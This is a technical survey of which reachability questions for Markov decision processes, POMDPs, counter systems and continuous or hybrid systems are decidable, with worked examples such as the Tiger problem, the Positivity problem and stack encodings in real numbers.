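Their algorithm for limit-sure reachability removes the counters one at a time. It explores the system until a control state recurs with at least one counter higher and none lower. The controller can repeat that stretch to raise the counter as high as it likes, so the algorithm treats the counter as unlimited and drops it. Once no counters remain, the MDP is finite, and limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide. In the robot example, charging returns the robot to the same place with more charge, so the algorithm drops the charge counter. The robot can then try the stairs as often as it likes and succeeds with probability 1. The platform is therefore limit-sure reachable in the original system, even though no policy reaches it with probability 1.

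If only chance changes the counters, the three problems are again undecidable with two counters. The controller now chooses each instruction and chance carries it out. If the controller chooses to subtract from a counter that is 0, chance has no available transition and the system is in a deadlock.

Sure reachability becomes decidable when deadlocks are forbidden, but almost-sure and limit-sure reachability remain undecidable. To avoid deadlocks, the undecidability construction makes each subtraction a random choice between subtracting and waiting to try again. If the counter is positive, the subtraction eventually happens with probability 1. If it is 0, the system waits forever. The controller must therefore still simulate the machine correctly to reach the target with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The construction no longer works for sure reachability, because the system can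 wait forever even when the counter is positive.

### One counter, recursion and lossy channels

Several guarantees are decidable for systems with a single counter, even if both the controller and chance can change it. For example, *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a controller can make a queue empty with probability 1, where the counter is the number of jobs in the queue. If the queue must become empty while the system is in one of a specified set of control states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, but the problem can be decided in exponential time.

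Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, list two questions about one-counter MDPs as open: whether the value exceeds a given number $p$, and whether emptying the queue in selected control states is limit-sure. Algorithms exist to approximate the highest probability of emptying the queue at all.

A recursive MDP models a program whose procedures can call each other, with some choices left to a controller and others to chance. It is equivalent to an MDP with an unbounded stack, which holds the calls that have not yet returned. It is decidable in polynomial time whether some trajectory returns from the first call. Piribauer and Baier report that it is undecidable in general whether the highest probability of returning is 1. They also report that if each procedure has only one exit, both this question and the comparison of that probability with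 $p$ are decidable in polynomial space.

With one exit, polynomial equations describe the values. Suppose a procedure returns at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise calls itself twice before returning. Its probability $x$ of ever returning satisfies

$$x=0.4+0.6\,x^2,$$

because both calls have to return. This is the equation for the random walk that steps up with probability 0.6, and its least solution is again $2/3$. If a controller has a choice, the right-hand side becomes a maximum of such expressions, and an algorithm for the arithmetic of real numbers can compare the least solution with $p$. If a procedure has several exits, the caller may continue differently after each one. The controller's best choice can then depend on every call still waiting on the stack.

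A channel system consists of processes that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length. If messages are never lost, a queue can store a Turing machine's tape, and reachability is undecidable. In a lossy channel system, each waiting message may disappear at random. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, by Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, recalls that for such systems it is decidable whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1, and whether some policy reaches it with positive probability. But it is undecidable whether some policy visits a given set of states infinitely often with positive probability.

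The table summarises these results. The goal is a set of control states in the first five rows, an empty queue for one counter, and the return from the first call for recursion.

| System | Can some trajectory reach the goal? | Can a policy guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| VASS, controller and chance both change counters | decidable | undecidable with two counters |
| VASS, only the controller changes counters | decidable | decidable |
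| VASS, only chance changes counters | decidable | undecidable with two counters |
| The same, without deadlocks | decidable | sure: decidable; almost-sure and limit-sure: undecidable |
| Lossy channels | decidable | with probability 1: decidable |
| One counter | decidable | with probability 1: decidable; value above $p$: open |
| Recursion, one exit per procedure | decidable | decidable, including value above $p$ |
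| Recursion in general | decidable | undecidable whether the value is 1 |

### Decisive systems

Even where the exact value is out of reach, an algorithm can sometimes estimate it to any accuracy. Consider first a decisive system without a controller, which with probability 1 reaches either the goal or a hopeless state, from which the goal is unreachable. For every $n$,

$$\Pr(\text{goal within } n \text{ steps})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{goal})\ \le\ 1-\Pr(\text{hopeless state within } n \text{ steps}).$$

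The gap between the two bounds is the probability that the outcome is still undecided. In a decisive system the gap tends to 0, so an algorithm can increase $n$ until it is small enough. The algorithm must also recognise hopeless states, so the method works only if possible reachability is decidable.

The random walk that steps up with probability 0.6 is not decisive. It can reach the target from every state, so the upper bound on the probability of reaching it stays at 1. Suppose the walk also stops permanently with probability 0.1 at each step. Then the probability that it is still undecided after $n$ steps is at most $0.9^n$, so 44 steps are enough to compute the reachability probability to within 0.01.

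A VASS whose moves are all random is decisive if the goal is a control state. The backward search ends after some number $N$ of rounds, so from any configuration that can reach the goal, the probability of reaching it within $N$ steps is at least some fixed positive number. With probability 1, the system therefore reaches either the goal or a configuration from which the goal is unreachable. This lets an algorithm estimate the probability of reaching the goal, which is impossible in general once a controller makes some of the moves.

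Lossy channels are decisive for another reason. Suppose each step adds at most one message and every waiting message disappears with probability 0.1. When more than ten messages are waiting, the system loses more than one per step on average, so long queues tend to shrink. Whatever the controller does, the system keeps returning to a finite set of configurations with short queues, called a finite attractor. Because the attractor contains only finitely many configurations, each time the system returns to it, the probability of reaching the goal is either zero or at least some fixed positive number.

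Bertrand and colleagues extend decisiveness to MDPs. Since a controller can either seek the goal or avoid it, they define separate conditions for the highest and the lowest probability of reaching it.

When the value is the highest probability of reaching the goal, a state is hopeless if no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it. The MDP is sup-decisive if every memoryless deterministic policy reaches the goal or a hopeless state with probability 1. If each state has finitely many actions, the highest probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps is a lower bound on the value, and the highest probability of avoiding hopeless states for $n$ steps is an upper bound. In a sup-decisive MDP, both bounds converge to the value as $n$ grows.

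A system in which a robot can wait forever below the platform is not sup-decisive, because the robot may reach neither the goal nor a state from which the goal is unreachable. In finite MDPs, collapsing end components solves this problem. The simulation of the endless program is not sup-decisive either. A controller that makes only true claims runs forever without reaching STOP, even though it always has some chance of reaching STOP by making a false claim.

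The condition for the lowest probability is weaker. When each state has finitely many actions, it requires that under every memoryless deterministic policy the system reaches, with probability 1, either the goal or a state from which some policy avoids the goal for certain. Bertrand and colleagues call such an MDP inf-decisive. Every finite MDP satisfies this condition, including the waiting robot, which can avoid the platform from where it stands. Every MDP with a finite attractor also satisfies it.

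If the goal is a set of unsafe states, the lowest probability of reaching it measures how safe the best policy is, so Bertrand and colleagues can approximate that safety for lossy channels. It is an open problem whether the highest probability of reaching a desired state can always be approximated, but they show how to do so under an extra condition that an algorithm can check.

### The Skolem and Positivity problems

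Nobody has found an algorithm that decides whether the value of a one-counter MDP exceeds $p$, or proved that none exists. Such an algorithm would also solve a number theory problem that has been open for decades.

In a linear recurrence sequence of order $k$, each term is a fixed linear combination of the $k$ terms before it. The Fibonacci numbers have order 2, since each is the sum of the previous two. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence contains a 0, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least 0. Both concern a single trajectory with no choice or chance, because each step applies the same linear rule to the list of the last $k$ terms.

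Piribauer and Baier translate the Positivity problem into a question about the value of a one-counter MDP. Take the recurrence

$$u_w=\tfrac1{30}\,u_{w-1}-\tfrac1{40}\,u_{w-2}.$$

The MDP has two special control states, $A$ and $B$. From $A$ with counter $w$, it returns to $A$ with counter $w-1$ with probability 1/30, goes to $B$ with counter $w-2$ with probability 1/40, and otherwise falls into a trap. From $B$ it does the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped. Let $V_A(w)$ and $V_B(w)$ be the values of the two control states with counter $w$. Then

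$$V_A(w)=\tfrac1{30}V_A(w-1)+\tfrac1{40}V_B(w-2),\qquad V_B(w)=\tfrac1{30}V_B(w-1)+\tfrac1{40}V_A(w-2).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference $d(w)=V_A(w)-V_B(w)$ satisfies the recurrence. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the minus sign comes from swapping $A$ and $B$. If the recurrence's coefficients are too large to be probabilities, multiplying the $n$th term of the sequence by $\lambda^n$ for a small positive $\lambda$ shrinks them without changing the sign of any term.

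Another part of the MDP sets the first differences, so that $d(w)=u_w$ for every $w$. The MDP starts by raising the counter to a random $w$, and the controller then chooses between $A$ and $B$. Choosing $A$ is at least as good as choosing $B$ exactly when $u_w\ge0$, so the policy that always chooses $A$ is optimal exactly when no term of the sequence is negative. This policy's probability of success is a computable rational number $p$, so the value exceeds $p$ exactly when some term is negative.

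The difficulty comes from the controller's choices. If every move is random, polynomial space is enough to decide whether a one-counter system succeeds with probability greater than $p$. Piribauer and Baier prove that it is also Positivity-hard to decide a safety question, whether some policy can, with probability greater than $p$, keep a battery from ever running out. Both of these questions about policies are therefore undecidable if Positivity is undecidable, but a proof that Positivity is decidable would not settle them.

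Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) review the two number-theoretic problems in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*. Positivity is at least as hard as Skolem, because an integer linear recurrence sequence $v_n$ contains no 0 exactly when $v_n^2-1$, which is also a linear recurrence sequence, is never negative. Skolem is decidable up to order 4 and Positivity up to order 5. For simple sequences, whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots, Positivity is decidable up to order 9.

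Deciding Positivity at order 6 would require new results on how well fractions can approximate certain numbers. Let $\theta$ be an angle whose sine and cosine are non-zero fractions, such as 4/5 and 3/5, and let $r$ be a positive fraction. Then

$$r\sin(n\theta)-n\,(1-\cos(n\theta))$$

is a linear recurrence sequence of order 6. It can be positive only when $n\theta$ is very close to a multiple of $2\pi$, at a distance of roughly $2r/n$ or less. This means that some fraction $m/n$ lies within about $r/(\pi n^2)$ of $\theta/2\pi$. By testing the signs of such sequences for different values of $r$, an algorithm for Positivity could compute how closely fractions approximate $\theta/2\pi$, relative to the squares of their denominators. Bacik and colleagues report that mathematicians consider this out of reach for any angle of this kind.

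They also give a specific sequence of order 6 for which nobody can yet solve the Skolem problem:

$$u_n=n+8\,\operatorname{Re}\bigl((8+i)^n\bigr)+4\,\operatorname{Re}\bigl((-4+7i)^n\bigr).$$

Here $\operatorname{Re}$ stands for the real part of a complex number. The first terms are 12, 49, 374 and 6,003. Computer searches suggest that no term equals 0, but there is no proof.

The Skolem and Positivity problems were still open in November 2026. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) describes Skolem as open, and Positivity as not known to be decidable for a wider class that includes these sequences. *Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras* (2026) gives order 4 as the limit for Skolem.

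*Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) shows that Skolem is decidable if a strengthened form of the Cramér–Granville conjecture holds. The Cramér–Granville conjecture says that gaps between consecutive primes near $n$ are at most about $(\log n)^2$. The strengthened form would imply that sequences have no zeros beyond a certain very large bound, so an algorithm could check every term up to that bound. The argument needs many primes in an interval of length about $n^{1/4}$ just below $n$, but known theorems guarantee primes only in much longer intervals. Even a proof of the strengthened conjecture would leave Positivity open, because the argument limits where a sequence can be 0 but not where it can be negative.

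## Why is reachability undecidable with finitely many states when the state is hidden?

Algorithms can decide every level of reachability guarantee for a finite MDP, but they assume the agent can see its current state. If a robot has to infer its position from an unreliable sensor, it can hold infinitely many different beliefs about where it is, even if it has only a handful of possible positions. No algorithm can compute, or even approximate, the highest probability of reaching a goal for all such problems.

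### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After each action, the agent receives an observation that depends on chance and on the hidden state. A policy chooses the next action based on the actions and observations so far. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists robot navigation, medical treatment under uncertain diagnoses and dialogue systems among the uses of this model.

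The agent's belief is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. In a standard example, the Tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the goal lies behind the other. The agent can open a door, which ends the episode, or listen. Suppose that listening points to the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and to the other door with probability 0.15. If $b$ is the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left, a sound from the left changes it to

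$$b'=\frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b+0.15\,(1-b)}.$$

If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, one sound from the left raises it to 0.85 and a second raises it to about 0.97. A sound from the right would then lower it back to 0.85. After $d$ more sounds from the left than from the right, the odds that the tiger is on the left are $(17/3)^d$ to 1, so the agent can have infinitely many beliefs even though the tiger can only be behind one of two doors.

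In general, let $T(o,q\mid q',a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $q'$ produces observation $o$ and leads to state $q$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(q)=\frac{\sum_{q'} b(q')\,T(o,q\mid q',a)}{\sum_{q''}\sum_{q'} b(q')\,T(o,q''\mid q',a)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of observing $o$ and ending in $q$, and the denominator is the probability of observing $o$ at all.

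The agent can calculate its belief, so we can treat the belief as a visible state. A finite POMDP is therefore a fully observed MDP with infinitely many states. In the Tiger problem, listening at belief 0.85 changes the belief to 0.97 with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$ and to 0.5 with probability 0.255.

This belief MDP is easy to solve. The agent can listen until it has heard five more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the door on the other side, which succeeds with probability 0.9998. Waiting for a larger lead brings the probability closer to 1 without reaching it. Reaching the goal is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure, which cannot happen in a finite MDP with visible states. To prove undecidability, we need POMDPs whose belief updates can simulate a computation.

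### An agent that observes nothing

Suppose the observations give the agent no information. Its policy then amounts to a fixed list of actions, since it never learns anything that could change its plan. Choosing at random between lists does not help, because the probability of reaching the target is then an average of the lists' probabilities.

Such a POMDP is essentially a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter, makes a random transition on each letter, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. To turn the automaton into a POMDP, we make each letter an action and add a "submit" action, which leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to a trap. The value of the POMDP is the supremum of the acceptance probabilities over all words.

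Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts some word with probability greater than a given threshold. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents their proof and two later ones, by Volker Claus (1981) and by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton (1989). *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) extends the result to planning and POMDPs.

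### Checking a computation with coin tosses

Condon and Lipton reduce the halting problem for two-counter machines to a question about automata, using ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds. In a simplified version of their construction, the agent spells out a complete run of the machine. For each step it writes the line number, then one *a* for each unit in $x$ and one *b* for each unit in $y$. The doubling program that starts with $x=2$ gives the word

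1aa 2a 3ab 1abb 2bb 3bbb 1bbbb 4bbbb.

An automaton can check that the run starts correctly, follows the program from line to line and ends at STOP. It can also check the zero tests, because a counter at 0 is written with no letters. But it cannot store an arbitrarily large number, so it cannot check directly that each counter carries over correctly to the next step.

The automaton uses coins for this. Let $i$ be the number the next step should contain and $j$ the number it does contain. The automaton can run either of two tests.

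- **Equality test:** toss four coins for each unit of $i$ and each unit of $j$. The test passes if all the coins land heads, which has probability $2^{-4(i+j)}$.
- **Difference test:** choose $i$ or $j$ with a fair coin, and toss eight coins for each unit of the chosen number. The test passes if all of these land heads, which has probability $\tfrac12\,(2^{-8i}+2^{-8j})$.

During either test, the automaton only has to remember whether every coin so far has landed heads. If $i=j$, the two probabilities are equal. Otherwise the difference test is more likely to pass, by a factor of

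$$\tfrac12\left(2^{4(i-j)}+2^{4(j-i)}\right)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(16+\tfrac1{16}\right)\ >\ 8.$$

At the start of each run, the automaton tosses a fair coin to choose one of the tests, then applies it to every comparison in the run. If all the comparisons pass, it records "genuine" if it chose the equality test and "forged" if it chose the difference test. If any comparison fails, it records nothing. The two verdicts are equally likely for a correct run, but "forged" is more than eight times as likely as "genuine" for a run with a mistake in a counter.

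Verdicts are extremely rare. For the doubling run above, the probability of a verdict is $2^{-152}$, so the agent would have to repeat these seven steps about $10^{46}$ times to have a good chance of getting one. This does not affect the proof, because the reachability question sets no limit on the number of steps.

The automaton accepts at the first "genuine" verdict and rejects at the second "forged" one.

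- If the machine halts, the agent can repeat the correct run until two verdicts are almost certain to have occurred. The automaton then rejects only if both are "forged", which has probability 1/4. The probability of acceptance therefore approaches 3/4.
- If the machine never halts, every run that ends at STOP contains a mistake. Each verdict is "genuine" with probability at most 1/9, so the automaton accepts with probability at most 2/9, whatever the agent writes.

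The proof depends on hiding the coins from the agent. An agent that knew the automaton had chosen the equality test could write a forged run with small numbers, which need few coins to land heads. If the agent could see everything, the system would be a finite MDP, whose value is computable.

### How far the result extends

An algorithm that could tell a value above 2/3 from a value below 1/3 would thus decide the halting problem. Using more coins and requiring more "forged" verdicts before rejection widens the gap between the two cases. Rote states that for any $\varepsilon>0$, the construction can ensure that either some word has an acceptance probability above $1-\varepsilon$ or every word has one below $\varepsilon$. It follows that no algorithm can estimate the value to within any fixed error below 1/2, and always answering 1/2, whatever the POMDP, already guarantees an error of at most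 1/2. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues use the same gap in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) to show that average rewards and total rewards without a deadline are undecidable too.

The problem is undecidable even when the POMDP is small. Rote gives a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which no algorithm can decide, given the starting probabilities, whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/4. Adding the submit action turns this into a POMDP with 13 states and 54 actions in which only the initial belief varies.

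The undecidability of limit-sure reachability needs a separate proof, because in the construction above the value is below 1 even if the machine halts. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton has value 1. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places this problem on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, above the halting problem. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) shows that the problem stays undecidable for automata with a single random transition.

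Sensitivity to exact probabilities is only part of the difficulty. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) considers automata that specify which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. No algorithm can separate the automata that have value 1 for every choice of probabilities from those that have value 1 for none.

### What remains computable

Several related questions about a finite POMDP do have algorithms.

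| Question | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| Highest probability of reaching the goal within $N$ steps | compute it |
| Possible, sure and almost-sure reachability | decide each one |
| Limit-sure reachability | nothing that works in every case |
| Highest probability of ever reaching the goal | confirm lower bounds, but not estimate it |
| Highest probability of staying in a safe set forever | estimate it to any accuracy |
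| Highest expected discounted reward | estimate it to any accuracy |

With a deadline, there are only finitely many possible histories, so a computer can examine them all. Without one, a policy that follows a nearly optimal policy for $k$ steps and then acts arbitrarily is still nearly optimal if $k$ is large enough. But no algorithm can calculate a sufficient $k$ in every case, because it could then estimate the value by looking $k$ steps ahead, and estimating the value is undecidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that an algorithm can decide a version of the limit-sure question in which the agent's memory is restricted.

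Discounting has much the same effect as a deadline. It multiplies a reward earned after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If each reward is at most 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, all rewards after step 149 together add less than 0.01 to the total. Madani and colleagues proved that comparing the discounted value with an exact threshold is still undecidable. Discounting also makes a goal that the agent reaches only after $10^{46}$ repetitions worth almost nothing, so a discounted value near 0 does not show that the goal is unreachable.

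Almost-sure reachability depends only on the support of the belief, which is the set of states with positive probability. A POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n-1$ supports. An algorithm can search these supports like the states of a finite MDP, except that it deletes a support if at least one of its states cannot lead to the goal through permitted actions. An agent that then picks permitted actions at random reaches the goal with probability 1, regardless of how its belief is distributed over the support.

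### Why staying safe is easier than arriving

An algorithm can in general approach the value only from below for reachability, but for staying inside a safe set it can compute lower and upper bounds that both converge to the value.

The upper bound is the highest probability of staying inside for $N$ steps. Since the agent has finitely many actions and observations, this bound falls towards the value as $N$ grows.

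For the lower bound, the algorithm finds every support from which a policy can stay inside with certainty. Suppose the agent acts for $N$ steps, picks one of these supports, and from then on acts as if the true state were in it. If the agent is still inside after $N$ steps and the true state is in the chosen support, it stays inside forever. For each $N$, the algorithm can compute the highest probability that both conditions hold.

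These lower bounds rise to the value. Under the best policy, if a trajectory stays inside forever, then with probability 1 the chance of staying inside, given the history so far, tends to 1. If this chance is exactly 1 at some belief, a policy can stay inside for certain from that belief's support. Beliefs that are close together have nearly the same value, and the set of all beliefs is closed and bounded. So when the chance is close to 1, the belief must place almost all its probability on one of the supports the algorithm found.

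This argument fails for reaching a goal. In the Tiger problem, the initial belief has value 1, but no policy succeeds with probability 1 from its support. If listening pointed to the correct door only half the time, the same supports and transitions would be possible, but the value would be 1/2. So a list of good supports is not enough to determine which beliefs have a value near 1.

Fijalkow and colleagues report that the value for safety can be approximated in every POMDP. But according to Madani and colleagues, it is undecidable whether a policy can avoid certain states with more than a given probability.

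### POMDPs that keep or recover information

The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute correct lower and upper bounds on reachability probabilities in POMDPs by working with finitely many beliefs. These bounds are not guaranteed to converge in general. Recent work has looked for classes of POMDPs for which they do converge.

*Revelations* (2024) studies revealing POMDPs, in which the agent learns its exact state from time to time with probability 1. An example is a robot whose satellite positioning works only now and then. Each time the robot learns its position, its belief returns to one of $n$ beliefs, where $n$ is the number of states. A lossy channel system similarly keeps returning to short queues. An algorithm can decide whether a policy achieves goals such as visiting a set infinitely often with probability 1. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026)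 shows that an algorithm can also approximate the best long-run average reward, and that this takes exponential time in the worst case.

Fijalkow and colleagues study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once the agent knows the current state, it knows every later state too, and the support of its belief never grows. The Tiger problem belongs to this class because the tiger stays put. The card games with a missing or duplicate card also belong to it if the player starts with a probability for each card.

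A tiger that secretly changes doors with probability 0.1 each time the agent listens would fall outside the class. The agent would lose information as well as gain it. Its belief that the tiger was on the left would never exceed about 0.977, however many sounds came from that side, so the value would be about 0.977 instead of 1.

For posterior-deterministic POMDPs, the algorithm estimates the value to any accuracy. It builds a tree of the beliefs the agent can reach and uses the tree to compute lower and upper bounds on the value. Some branches would stay undecided forever without further rules, so the algorithm adds three operations.

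- **Split.** If the agent can keep sampling observations that distinguish some of the possible states, the algorithm treats these states separately, as if the agent already knew which group it was in. In the Tiger problem, the agent can win for certain if it knows where the tiger is, so the value is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot1=1$.
- **Exit.** If the agent can stay within a group of supports but learns nothing there, it can reach only finitely many beliefs without leaving. The algorithm compares all the ways to leave and takes the best. If listening is useless, the only way out is to open a door, and the value is 1/2.
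- **Cut.** The algorithm drops any state whose probability falls below $\varepsilon/(2n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Suppose that a working beacon flashes with probability 1/2 at each step and a broken one never does. If the two are equally likely at first, the probability that the beacon works is $1/(2^k+1)$ after $k$ steps without a flash. This never reaches 0, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $n=4$ the algorithm drops the possibility after ten steps.

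Splits and cuts both shrink the support, which never grows back, so they can occur at most $n-1$ times on any branch, and the cuts add an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The worst-case running time is triply exponential in the size of the POMDP, so the result establishes what is computable but does not yet give a practical method. The argument does not apply to the automaton that checks two-counter machines, because that automaton keeps tossing new coins that the agent cannot see.

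### Targets that are sets of distributions

Reachability can also be undecidable for a finite MDP with visible states if the target is a set of probability distributions. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two interpretations of a transition probability. Under the chance interpretation, a probability of 0.2 means that one system moves with probability 0.2, while under the mass interpretation it means that 20% of a large population moves.

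In *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Genest and Vyas (2018) give a simplified model of yeast cells with a high, medium or low concentration of a protein. Each action places the cells on a saline or a sorbitol substrate. If all the cells start with a low concentration, 20% are high after one step on saline and 31% after two. A target might be that at least 30% of the cells are high.

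If all the cells are on the same substrate, their distribution changes exactly like the belief of an agent that observes nothing. Tsai and colleagues use this to reduce the undecidable problem about automata to reaching a set of distributions. The automaton's letters become actions, and the target set contains every distribution with at least a given fraction of the population in accepting states. The difficulty comes from having to apply the same action to cells in different states, not from hidden information, since the experimenter knows the distribution at every step.

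If the action can instead depend on each cell's state, nobody has proved that reaching a set of distributions is undecidable, but the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, whose decidability is open.

A similar contrast appears when the population must stay inside a set of distributions forever. Suppose the share of high cells must stay between 1/4 and 1/2. On saline, a population with 5/12 high, 1/3 medium and 1/4 low never changes, so it always meets the condition. Akshay and colleagues prove that when cells in different states can receive different actions, and the safe set is closed and convex, we can decide whether any starting distribution can stay safe by looking for an unchanging one in the set, which takes polynomial time. With a shared action, the same question is undecidable, at least for convex sets that may leave out part of their boundary. The proof for separate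 actions relies on the fact that a mixture of two safe populations is also safe. This can fail with a shared action, because each population may need a different action to stay safe.

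## Does undecidability hold for continuous systems such as robots?

If a model represents a robot's position as an exact real number, the number's infinitely many digits can serve as unlimited memory. Reachability is then undecidable even for systems that stay within a small region. Physical robots have limited precision, however, and researchers disagree about how much of the result holds once the model includes noise.

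### A stack inside a real number

A stack is a pile of bits in which a program can only add, read or remove the top one. To store a stack as a number between 0 and 1, write its bits after a binary point, with the top bit first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.101 in binary, which is $\tfrac12+\tfrac18=0.625$. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic on the number $x$:

- **Push** a bit $b$: replace $x$ by $(x+b)/2$.
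- **Read** the top bit: it is 1 if $x\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise.
- **Pop** a top bit $b$: replace $x$ by $2x-b$.

Pushing 1 onto the example gives $(0.625+1)/2=0.8125$, or 0.1101 in binary. This is at least 1/2, so the top bit is 1, and popping it gives $2\cdot0.8125-1=0.625$ again.

In this encoding, an empty stack and a stack of zeros both give $x=0$, so a program cannot detect when the stack is empty. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, solve this by writing the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Pushing $b$ now replaces $x$ by $(x+2b+1)/4$, and popping $b$ replaces it by $4x-2b-1$. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes $\tfrac34+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac3{64}\approx0.859$.

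| Stack | Value of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| Top bit 0 | at least 1/4 and below 1/2 |
| Top bit 1 | at least 3/4 and below 1 |

The gaps between these ranges let a continuous function read the stack. Clamping $4x-2$ to $[0,1]$, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, gives the top bit. Clamping $4x$ in the same way gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

Siegelmann and Sontag used neurons that compute such clipped sums to build a recurrent neural network, whose outputs feed back into it as inputs. With 1,058 neurons, it can run any program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0. The proof depends on the clipping. If the neurons are purely linear, the same question is the Skolem problem, and it is not known whether that is decidable. If the neurons output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely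 many states, so the question is decidable.

### Two dimensions are enough

The two halves of a Turing machine's tape are stacks, so two numbers $x$ and $y$ can store them, and the whole tape is a point in a square. Let the top bit of $y$ be the bit at the current position, and suppose the program's instruction is "if you read a 1, write a 0 and move right". The machine pops 1 from $y$ and pushes 0 onto $x$, so the instruction is

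$$(x,y)\ \mapsto\ \bigl(\tfrac12x,\ 2y-1\bigr)\qquad\text{when } y\ge\tfrac12.$$

It moves the point $(0.625,\ 0.75)$ to $(0.3125,\ 0.5)$. Every other instruction also has a linear formula in some region of the square. Each program line has its own copy of the square, so the copy containing the point identifies the line that comes next. One step of the machine is therefore a piecewise-linear map of the plane, with finitely many regions and one linear formula for each.

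*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) uses this correspondence to prove that no algorithm can decide whether the trajectory from a given starting point ever enters a given region. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) shows that two-dimensional piecewise-linear maps can carry out any computation, and that one-dimensional maps must be more complicated to do so.

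Moore distinguishes undecidability from chaos. In a standard chaotic system, a small error in the starting point grows exponentially, so forecasting ten steps further ahead takes about ten more binary digits of the starting point. But each step only shifts the digits by one place, so anyone who knows the starting point exactly can read the answer from its digits. In a system that simulates a Turing machine, reachability is undecidable even if the starting point is an exactly known fraction.

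Such systems can take a physical form. Moore describes a particle that bounces between finitely many parabolic mirrors in three dimensions, where each mirror stretches or squeezes one part of the beam as the map requires. *Classical billiards can compute* (2025) constructs, for each Turing machine, a flat billiard table with fixed walls on which a single ball simulates the machine.

A piecewise-linear map, like a two-counter machine, is an MDP with only one policy and one trajectory, so reachability is undecidable at every level of guarantee, from possible to sure.

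### Clocks, tanks and stopwatches

Engineers often model a digital controller and its physical surroundings as a hybrid automaton, which has finitely many modes, such as "valve open" and "valve closed", and real-valued variables that change continuously within each mode. Grover and colleagues note that hybrid automata are a special case of MDPs with uncountably many states, where an action can specify how long to wait before the next mode switch.

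The simplest hybrid automata are timed automata, whose only real-valued variables are clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, and the automaton can reset them to 0 or compare them with fixed numbers. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the 1990s that reachability for timed automata is decidable and PSPACE-complete. Suppose the fixed numbers are whole numbers up to 5. Then all clock readings above 5 behave alike. For readings up to 5, the only relevant facts are which whole numbers each clock lies between and the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole numbers. An algorithm can search these finitely many cases like the states of a finite system.

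Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, asked how far one can extend this. In one of their examples, the water in a tank falls at 2 to 4 cm per second in one valve position and rises at 1 to 3 cm per second in the other. They prove that reachability remains decidable for variables of this kind under two conditions:

- The automaton never compares two variables that change at different rates.
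- Whenever a variable's rate changes, the automaton gives the variable a new value that does not depend on the old one.

The proof replaces each variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values, then translates the result into a timed automaton. A system with $n$ variables needs $2n+1$ clocks.

A real tank keeps its water when the valve switches, so it breaks the second condition. Henzinger and colleagues show that reachability becomes undecidable when a timed automaton gains just one variable that can switch between two different rates without a reset. A stopwatch is such a variable, because it runs at rate 1 or stands still at rate 0.

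An automaton can multiply if it can change a variable's rate without resetting the variable. A tank that fills for $t$ seconds at 2 cm per second and then drains at 1 cm per second takes $2t$ seconds to empty, which doubles the length of time. For rates of 2 and 1, Henzinger and colleagues store a counter value $u$ as the clock reading $2\cdot2^{-u}$, so the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting 1 from the counter doubles the reading, and adding 1 halves it. The clock never has to exceed a fixed limit because the readings for large counter values lie close together near 0.

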